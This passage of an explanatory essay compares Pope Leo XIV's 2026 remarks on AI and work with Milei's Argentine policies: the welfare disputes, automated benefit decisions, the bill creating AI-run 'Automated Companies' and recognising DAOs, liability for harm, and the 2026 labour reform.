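Leo is right that many poor people now have AI on their phones, and it can be useful to them. A seamstress can ask it to write to a customer or work out what to charge for a dress. It is less clear how much this raises incomes. The best evidence comes from Kenya, where Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave a random half of 640 small-business owners an AI adviser on WhatsApp. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2023), they found no effect on average. Owners whose businesses had been doing well earned about 15% more, but those who had been struggling did about 8% worse, apparently because they asked about harder problems and followed advice that didn't work for them. Current systems are much better than the one in that experiment, but even excellent advice is of limited use to a vendor who can't afford stock.

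The movements may gain more by using the technology together. Perfil's *Movimientos populares, sindicalistas y académicos llamaron a transformar el mensaje* (2026) reports that a week after the speech, leaders from UTEP and the CGT, the main union federation, signed a joint document with business people and academics. Their example of cooperation was CUIDARnos, an elderly-care platform that UTEP figures, carers' cooperatives and business people had started just over a year earlier. It aims to give carers better pay, more rights and a route to formal employment, and to send a replacement when a carer can't come. The organisers plan to add AI tools.

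Care is a sensible choice because the number of old people is rising and software can't help somebody out of bed. But a platform that assigns carers and manages risks has to do much of what Rappi's does. If the carers can vote on how it distributes shifts and what happens after a bad review, they will have a power that Rappi's couriers lacked. Otherwise they may have no more control over their work than the couriers had. The project is also too new to show whether families will pay enough to cover contributions and sick leave when they can hire someone informally for less.

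### The dispute over welfare payments

Milei and his ministers call the leaders of some movements "managers of poverty". They accuse these leaders of deciding who got welfare and using that power to fill their marches.

The design of the main programme made this possible. From 2020, Potenciar Trabajo paid more than a million people half the minimum wage for about 80 hours a month of community work, training or school. The state paid them directly into their accounts, but a movement or town council often ran the activity and reported attendance, so an organiser could threaten to report a woman absent if she missed a demonstration.

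Milei's government opened a complaints line in December 2023 and received thousands of calls. In 2024 a federal judge indicted Eduardo Belliboni, the leader of the Trotskyist organisation Polo Obrero, and several others. Prosecutors alleged that members had to march and hand over money to keep their benefits, and that the organisation had misused public funds with false invoices. Belliboni denies wrongdoing and calls the case political persecution. Polo Obrero is not part of UTEP, so even a conviction would prove little about the organisations that Leo met.

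The movements also drew criticism from their own side of politics. In 2022 Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, then the Peronist vice-president, said the state should take back control of welfare and stop outsourcing it to social organisations.

Pettovello's ministry stopped most food deliveries to neighbourhood kitchens while it audited them, and said in 2024 that nearly half of those it had checked did not exist. The movements replied that the register was out of date because many kitchens had opened during the pandemic and later moved or closed. Each explanation could be true of some kitchens. The ministry's position became harder to defend that May, when it emerged that it was holding about 5,000 tonnes of food in warehouses. A judge ordered the ministry to plan how to distribute the food.

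Research gives some support to each side. In *Protesta popular y redes clientelares en la Argentina* (2005), Germán Lodola examined how an earlier work programme distributed places among the provinces between 1996 and 2001. Protests by unemployed people brought a province more places, and so did political patronage. Because protests brought places, members had a practical reason to march even if nobody threatened them.

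The sociologist Marcos Pérez spent long periods with these organisations for *Proletarian Lives* (2022). Many people told him they had joined to get a benefit, as critics suspect. Those who stayed often did so because the work restored routines they had lost, such as getting up early, doing something useful and having colleagues. Leo's account of what the unemployed lose is very similar. These routines also make a threat from an organiser worse, since a woman could lose her routine and colleagues along with her payment.

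On this evidence, some leaders probably abused their position, but nobody has shown that most did. A government could have dealt with the abuse by having someone else check attendance. Milei's government went much further, ending the organisations' role as intermediaries, splitting the programme in two and keeping the payment at 78,000 pesos a month throughout 2024. Prices rose 118% that year, so by the end of it the payment bought less than half of what it had at the start.

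The government also increased the child allowance, which goes directly to parents, by much more than inflation. The government's defenders can say that this respects subsidiarity better than Potenciar Trabajo did, because a family is a smaller body than a movement and knows what it needs. That is a good argument for cash, but Leo praised organising nurseries and negotiating with paper mills, and giving individual mothers an allowance doesn't get those things done.

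### When software decides who gets help

If movements and town councils no longer vouch for people, the state has to rely more on its databases, which often contain very little about informal workers. When Argentina created an emergency payment during the 2020 lockdown, officials expected about 3.6 million people to qualify, but nearly nine million did. Ministries had no record of how millions of adults had been supporting themselves.

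Records can also mislead in the other direction. In January 2024 the government matched welfare lists against border records and announced that about 160,000 recipients of Potenciar Trabajo had travelled abroad. It presented this as a sign of abuse. Some recipients may well not have needed the money, but such a match can't distinguish a holiday in Brazil from a Bolivian-born farm worker's bus trip to her mother's funeral.

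Brazil's social security agency uses AI to process and decide claims. Rest of World reported in *Brazil's AI-powered social security app is wrongly rejecting claims* (2025) that the system was wrongly turning down rural workers with complicated or incomplete records. It rejected a former sugar-cane worker's pension claim within minutes because it had recorded her as a man. Automation speeds up simple claims, and getting money in a day instead of months helps a poor person a lot. But the mistakes fall mostly on people with irregular work histories, who are often the least able to appeal through an app.

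Officials may also trust a prediction too much. In 2018 the governor of Argentina's Salta province said on television that software developed with Microsoft could identify, years in advance, girls likely to become pregnant as teenagers. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires found that the software's developers had tested it partly on data they had also used to build it, which made it look far more accurate than it was.

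A neighbourhood organiser can be biased or corrupt, but she usually knows why someone's papers are missing. The movements could use that knowledge to help people appeal against wrong decisions without having any say over who gets paid.

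## The Milei government's deregulation of AI and the response to the pope

Article 20 of Argentina's 2000 personal data law already bars courts and public bodies, such as welfare offices, from basing a decision solely on an automated profile of someone's conduct or personality. The article applies only to the state, so it doesn't stop a bank from dismissing a clerk because of such a profile alone.

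Argentina has few other rules for this kind of software. In July 2025 it had no law setting a general framework for AI, according to *Dossier 312* (2025), a guide from the Biblioteca del Congreso de la Nación (Argentina's library of Congress). It had signed up to AI recommendations from the OECD and UNESCO, but these don't bind companies. Milei's policy is to keep this gap, which he didn't create and which is similar to those in many other countries.

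### What is law and what is only a plan

After the pope's speech, Antonio L. Martínez wrote in Perfil that the government offers no prior controls, limited liability for companies, and tax benefits for anyone who operates AI agents in the country. He is partly right, but his list combines old law, a bill still before Congress and an idea from a newspaper article.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Latest known status |
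|---|---|---|
| Personal data law | Stops courts and public bodies from relying on an automated profile alone | In force since 2000 |
| Labour reform (Law 27,802) | Changes how employers pay for dismissals and makes training at work a right | Congress passed it in February 2026 |
| New companies law | Recognises companies that software runs | Bill, in a Senate committee in early October 2026 |
| "Súper RIGI" | Gives tax, customs and currency incentives to investments above US$1 billion | The lower house passed the bill in June 2026 and sent it to the Senate |
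| Rules on AI harm and responsible use | Compensate people whom AI harms and regulate how companies use it | Bills from members of the lower house |
| Low taxes for AI companies | Attract them to Argentina | Milei and his deregulation minister proposed it in June 2026 |
| Patagonian data centre | Invests up to US$25 billion, with OpenAI as a possible customer | The companies announced it in October 2025 |

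The government has been more willing to use AI than to regulate it. In July 2024 the security ministry, then under Patricia Bullrich, created a police unit whose tasks include monitoring social media and predicting crimes from past data.

### Companies that software runs

The most unusual proposal is part of a bill to replace the 1972 companies law. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, is its main promoter, and the government sent it to Congress on 29 May 2026. It draws on an academic paper by Emiliano Kargieman, the Argentine chief executive of the satellite company Satellogic, according to *Milei y el proyecto para crear empresas dirigidas por IA* (Abel, 2026).

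El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina* explains that Argentine law doesn't currently allow a company without people. One company can own another, but humans have to represent it. The government's May draft, the Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), would change this. Article 14 would let a company of any ordinary type declare itself an "Automated Company" if it did business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needed no employees or other human resources for its ordinary operation. The company would have to put the declaration in its statutes and the word *Automatizada* in its name.

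Two sisters in Mendoza could, for example, register an automated company that translates technical manuals. They would put in some money, and their names would go into the public register. AI agents would find customers, translate the manuals, send invoices and pay for computing. The sisters would collect the profits without having to work on the translations. They wouldn't need an office either, since the draft lets a company have only an electronic address.

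The bill also recognises decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which usually keep their rules and money in programs on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. Members vote with digital tokens, and when a vote passes the program makes the payment itself. Sturzenegger told senators that AI would manage these companies and that they could hire humans for specific tasks, according to Convergencia Latina's *Lower house approves Super RIGI bill in first vote* (2026). The sisters would still control their translation company, but the members of a DAO could hand much of the control to the program as well. A flaw in the program can then put members' money at risk. In 2016 somebody exploited one in the code of an early organisation called The DAO and took about $50 million from its members.

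Pessarini (2026), in *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”*, reports that experts consider the bill a leap into the void without precedent anywhere. DAOs are a partial exception, because Wyoming has let them register as limited liability companies since 2021. Pessarini also describes the bill as giving legal personality to AI. In the May draft, however, the legal person is the company, as with an ordinary business, and the AI is something the company uses, so the sisters would own the business, not their agents.

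When Sturzenegger defended the bill in committee on 24 June, senators raised doubts about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs, and the meeting ended without a decision (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). The bill then stalled until the ruling party revived the debate in August (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*).

The government gave way on one point that month. Bullrich, who now leads the ruling party in the Senate, said it would make responsibility for automated companies much firmer, with a human or legal person answering for each one. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) concludes that this rules out a company with no human participation. That may be too strong, because although Bullrich spoke of "physical" people being responsible, she also said the board would need at least one legal person able to control the systems. A company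 is a legal person, so this requirement might allow one automated company to supervise another.

The bill was still in committee on 2 October, and members of the lower house, the Cámara de Diputados, have introduced alternatives. The *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)* would also cover automated companies and DAOs, but its title includes "human responsibility". The *Ley de Responsabilidad Civil por Daños de Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial* aims to guarantee effective compensation for people harmed by AI. The *Ley Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial Soberana* and the *Régimen Jurídico Aplicable para el Uso Responsable de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026) are wider bills that would regulate AI in general, and the first also seeks to build up Argentina's own AI industry.

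### Who would pay for harm

Most Argentine companies, like those in most of the world, already have limited liability, so their shareholders can lose what they invested but not their other assets. Article 14 applies the same principle to automated companies, which would pay from their own assets for harm their systems cause.

Suppose the sisters' company has 20 million pesos, and its agents mistranslate the safety instructions for an industrial press. Injured workers sue and are awarded 100 million, but they will get at most a fifth of that. An ordinary translation firm with the same assets would leave the same shortfall, but the workers might also sue a director who had ignored complaints about quality. If nobody works at the company, it is harder to show that anybody was careless. In June, Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026) raised the questions of how courts should attribute intention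 and responsibility, and what would count as proof, when a business has no human operators.

The draft gives victims some help through Article 3, which would let a court disregard the company's separate status and hold its owners liable if they had used it to break the law or frustrate other people's rights, even without proof that they meant any harm. But judges would have to use this power sparingly. Compulsory insurance would do more for the injured workers, but Article 14 doesn't require it. Bullrich's responsible person would make carelessness easier to prove, because somebody would have a duty to check on the agents, but the workers' compensation would still depend on how much money that person had.

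Another clause, unrelated to AI, could affect far more workers in the near future. Under Article 18, owners' liability would stay limited even when the company owes wages or taxes. Argentine courts have sometimes made owners or directors pay personally after their company employed people off the books, which is common in Argentina. If a restaurant closed with an empty bank account, its unregistered cook would find it harder to make the owners pay, although she could still try to use Article 3.

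### Prior controls and taxes

Martínez's phrase "no prior controls" is broadly accurate. A company can sell an AI system in Argentina without a licence or a safety test, except in products such as medical devices, which need approval whether or not they contain AI. This was also true under earlier governments. The bill would go further by limiting the requirements officials can add. Under Article 2, public registries couldn't issue resolutions that restrict the companies law or attach conditions to it, so a registrar couldn't, for example, require every automated lender to have a human complaints officer. Consumer law and criminal law would still apply, and a company whose main activity was criminal would face dissolution.

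Tax benefits are the weakest item on his list. A 2024 law already gives investments above $200 million a lower income tax rate, and the Súper RIGI bill would offer more to those above $1 billion. A large data centre might qualify, but an accountant in Rosario who replaces two assistants with AI agents would get nothing from either. Milei's competitive tax regime, so far only a proposal, is closer to what Martínez describes.

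Argentina's existing tax break for software companies rewards them for employing people, by giving them a credit worth up to 70% of the social security contributions they pay. A company with no employees would get no credit, but it would also pay no contributions, which would save it more than the credit is worth. These contributions add roughly a quarter to the cost of each salary. A clerk on a million pesos a month costs an employer about 1.25 million, so a program costing 1.1 million is cheaper even though it costs more than the clerk earns. The contributions predate Milei's government, and they probably encourage automation more than anything the government has yet done for AI.

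### The labour reform

On 27 February 2026 the Senate gave final approval to the labour reform, the government's main change to employment law, by 42 votes to 28, with two abstentions, as El Cronista reported in *Reforma laboral en el Senado*. Milei called the result "historic", and his chief of cabinet, Manuel Adorni, said the law's purpose was employment and flexibility, according to El Cronista (2026). The CGT union confederation had held a general strike against the reform eight days before the vote. Opponents have since introduced a bill to repeal it, the Cámara de Diputados' *Ley de Actualización Laboral* (2026).

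The reform changes the cost of replacing workers with software, although it doesn't mention the practice. An employer who dismisses someone without cause generally owes a month's pay for each year of service. Under the reform, large employers pay 1% of wages, and small ones 2.5%, into a Labour Assistance Fund that helps cover this severance. The state cuts their social security contributions to offset these payments.

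Suppose a bank has 1,000 clerks who have each worked there for ten years. Its account in the fund receives the equivalent of 120 monthly salaries a year, and each dismissal costs ten monthly salaries in severance. The bank can replace 12 clerks a year with software and pay all their severance from the fund. If it waits three years and then dismisses 400 at once, it will owe 4,000 monthly salaries and have 360 in the account. So the fund makes gradual automation cheaper but hardly affects the cost of a sudden mass dismissal.

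Easier dismissal could also save some jobs from automation. The American research on dismissal laws suggests that employers may prefer a person to a machine if they can afford to end the contract. The reform also lowers employers' contributions on some new staff for four years, which could help young applicants, although Argentina's payroll tax cuts of the 1990s are a discouraging precedent.

The law comes closest to Leo's position in its provisions on training. *Ley 27802 Modernización Laboral* (2026) adds an Article 11 bis to the labour contract law, declaring training at work a fundamental right of all workers, with equal access. The article doesn't specify who pays or how many hours a worker can claim. A 1995 law had already recognised the same right in nearly the same words, and went further by letting unions ask for training when a company brought in new technology.

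An earlier version of the reform, the Senado de la Nación's *Ley de Modernización Laboral* (2026), excluded independent platform workers, such as couriers and drivers, from the labour contract law. On that basis, a courier has no right to severance pay if an app closes their account.

### The government's case

According to Abel's summary, Milei and Sturzenegger argued in the Financial Times in June 2026 that AI would need new legal forms. In their view, the Dutch East India Company released the full potential of capitalism in 1602 by giving investors limited liability, and the Industrial Revolution needed this legal invention as much as it needed machines. They asked for a commitment to leave AI unregulated, arguing that premature and badly understood rules could kill it.

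Their history is shaky. The Industrial Revolution began in Britain more than 150 years after 1602, and most cotton mills there belonged to families or partnerships. Britain didn't offer limited liability to ordinary companies until 1855. Canals and railways did need many investors and got special permission from Parliament, so company law mattered, but it changed after new machines arrived at least as often as before.

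The government made a better argument to the Senate. Paula Taddei Farfán, an official in the president's legal secretariat, told senators that the bill would strengthen economic freedom, make investment easier and reduce regulatory costs. She said the state would stop presuming to know better than private individuals how to organise their businesses. Argentines have good reasons to distrust the state's judgement. In 2001 it froze their bank deposits, and from 2007 it published false inflation figures for years. A company deciding where to put an AI laboratory might well prefer a country with no regulator to one where each new government could use the regulator for its own ends.

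Regulation is also a heavier burden in a poorer country. A compulsory audit costing $50,000 could close a start-up with five employees in Córdoba. Argentina would need to find inspectors among a small number of AI specialists, whom foreign companies can pay in dollars. Slow adoption would also delay productivity gains. The Argentine Industrial Union and the consultancy Accenture estimated, in a study cited by El Cronista, that AI could raise labour productivity by 1.2 percentage points a year. That would come to nearly 13% over a decade, in an economy that has hardly grown since 2017. Accenture sells advice on AI, so it has an interest in a high estimate, but even half that gain would matter.

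"Will this work? We don't know," Sturzenegger said, but he added that it was worth trying because it might lead to things nobody has imagined. This is the most persuasive part of the case. A country can reasonably try an experiment that will probably fail if failure would do little harm and success would bring large benefits.

But the same study found that only one in three industrial companies in Argentina invests in AI. This is a problem for the government because the country has almost no AI rules, so regulation can't be what is stopping the rest. Expensive credit, low demand and a shortage of skilled staff are more likely reasons, and a promise not to regulate wouldn't address them.

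It is also unclear how much Argentina would gain from a company with no employees, no office and low taxes. The US state of Delaware collects more than $1 billion a year from companies that mostly operate elsewhere, or over $1,000 per resident. In Argentina, which has 46 million people, $1 billion would be about $22 per person. Automated companies could still help Argentines by selling them cheaper services, but they could do that from Delaware.

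The experiment is low-risk mainly for the people running it. Press operators could lose their hands, while the sisters risk 20 million pesos. Murray Rothbard, the American libertarian after whom Milei named one of his dogs, objected to limited liability in general on similar grounds. He thought it was fair to lenders, who can refuse the terms, but an illegitimate privilege when a company injures people who never agreed to them. A libertarian could therefore oppose Article 14 without accepting any of Leo's theology.

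Foreign critics attacked the bill well before Leo came to Argentina. In June, Milei argued publicly with the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had warned against it, according to Gestión's *Milei entra en disputa por su defensa en otorgar personalidad jurídica* (2026). Pessarini quotes Oscar Soria of the think tank The Common Initiative as saying that giving legal personality to an autonomous AI might be humanity's last idea. This fear is hard to reconcile with the draft, under which the company has human owners and a court can dissolve it. It would be more reasonable for a DAO whose program held its own money on computers in twenty countries, because an Argentine judge could order it to stop but nobody would be there to carry out the order. Abel, by contrast, suspects that the bill reflects some politicians' fascination with technology more than any real business opportunity.

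### Where Leo and the government differ

Very little of Leo's side of the comparison comes from his UCA speech, where he didn't mention the companies bill. His more specific positions come from *Magnifica Humanitas* and his addresses in August and October.

| Question | Leo XIV | Milei's government |
|---|---|---|
| Control before use | Independent oversight, rigorous checks and sometimes slower adoption | No licences or tests for AI, and a commitment not to introduce them |
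| Liability | Humans stay responsible, and people who suffer harm have a remedy | The company pays from its own assets; since August, the government also wants a responsible person |
| Legal personality | None for AI agents | None for the agent, but the company it runs would have it |
| Jobs | Measures to protect employment and retrain workers whenever a company automates | Cheaper hiring and dismissal, and a right to training |
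| Role of the state | Leaves to smaller bodies what they can do, but keeps its power to regulate | Leaves owners free to design their companies and sets as few limits as possible |

The two sides are closer on legal personality than they appear in the headlines. A government lawyer could tell Leo that the bill, like him, treats AI as a tool and not a person. But his worry about victims facing a faceless entity would still apply to the press operators, who would be suing a company with no staff and no office. Having a named human supervisor with real duties would address most of his concern, but having a company as supervisor would not.

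Milei and Leo disagree more deeply about controlling AI before its release. At Davos in 2024, Milei denied that markets fail when people trade voluntarily. If he is right, inspecting an AI system beforehand can only add costs, since customers will avoid bad systems. Leo is concerned about people who aren't customers, such as rejected job applicants. Under Milei's theory, they could only sue afterwards.

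Milei and Leo both say they want more people in work, but they disagree about how to achieve it. The government expects employers to hire more when hiring carries less risk. Leo wants workers protected before a company automates. The existing reform can't show who is right, because it is less than a year old and other parts of Milei's programme have affected employment far more.

They also agree on a good deal. Sturzenegger could repeat Leo's defence of private property, his praise for employers who take risks and his call for limits on the state. He would probably leave out the duties Leo attaches to ownership and the limits he sets on large corporations.

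### How Argentines responded

After Leo's first speech, to the authorities on 8 November, people close to Milei and to his sister Karina, his most trusted adviser, called the message "even-handed" and "very good", according to Obarrio (2026), in *El Papa habló de economía, salarios y jubilados ante Milei*. But Sieira (2026), in *El papa León XIV tocó cinco puntos sensibles para Milei*, contrasted Leo's call for dialogue with the government's words and record.

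The government found the speech at UCA harder to welcome. Obarrio (2026) reported in *El Gobierno lamenta que "todos interpretan que el Papa le habla a* that by the next morning officials were complaining that everyone thought the pope was talking to Milei when his message was for everybody. They said the president had asked people not to politicise the visit. They also admitted that Leo's statements affected the libertarian message, and considered it inevitable that the opposition would use them. Obarrio described the tension as being over social justice and human dignity, not AI.

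The response was mild by Milei's standards. Before he became president, he called Francis the representative of the evil one on earth, for which he later apologised. Quarrelling with such a popular visitor would have hurt Milei politically, and Leo made a quarrel easy to avoid by naming nobody. The officials were right that Leo had spoken in general terms, but his message still applied to the president, particularly because it asked public authorities to take preventive action.

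The press mostly treated the speech as a judgement on Milei. El Ágora Digital's *El Papa reivindicó la justicia social y complicó la maniobra de LLA* (2026) argued that the speech had spoiled an attempt by his party, La Libertad Avanza, to claim the pope's message as its own. Diario Junio thought that the principles behind the speech clashed with much of the government's economic policy. La Rosa, in *Carta de un León a otro*, imagined the pope handing two encyclicals to Milei, who likes to present himself as a lion. The speech does contrast with government policy, but Leo did not explicitly judge Milei, and these writers made that connection themselves.

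The CGT had the most to gain from Leo's words, since he had defended unions in the same year that Congress passed a reform they had gone on strike to stop. A week later, some of its leaders signed a joint document with business people and the popular movements, a modest success for Leo, who had asked employers and unions to cooperate. Leo had criticised only companies that pursue nothing but profit, so the business people who signed were not accepting a condemnation of business.

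On 17 November, the last day of his trip, Leo said he had asked Milei, when they met, to attend to those most in need, according to El Ágora Digital's *León XIV le pidió a Milei que atienda "a los más necesitados"* (2026). This private request to the president was about poverty, and it doesn't turn Leo's public warning about AI into a rebuke of Milei.

None of these accounts reports any change in policy after the speech. The government made its only real concession on AI in August, when it agreed to require a responsible person for every automated company. That followed objections from specialists and senators, more than two months before Leo spoke against legal personality for AI agents. The Senate can still decide whether the responsible person must be human.
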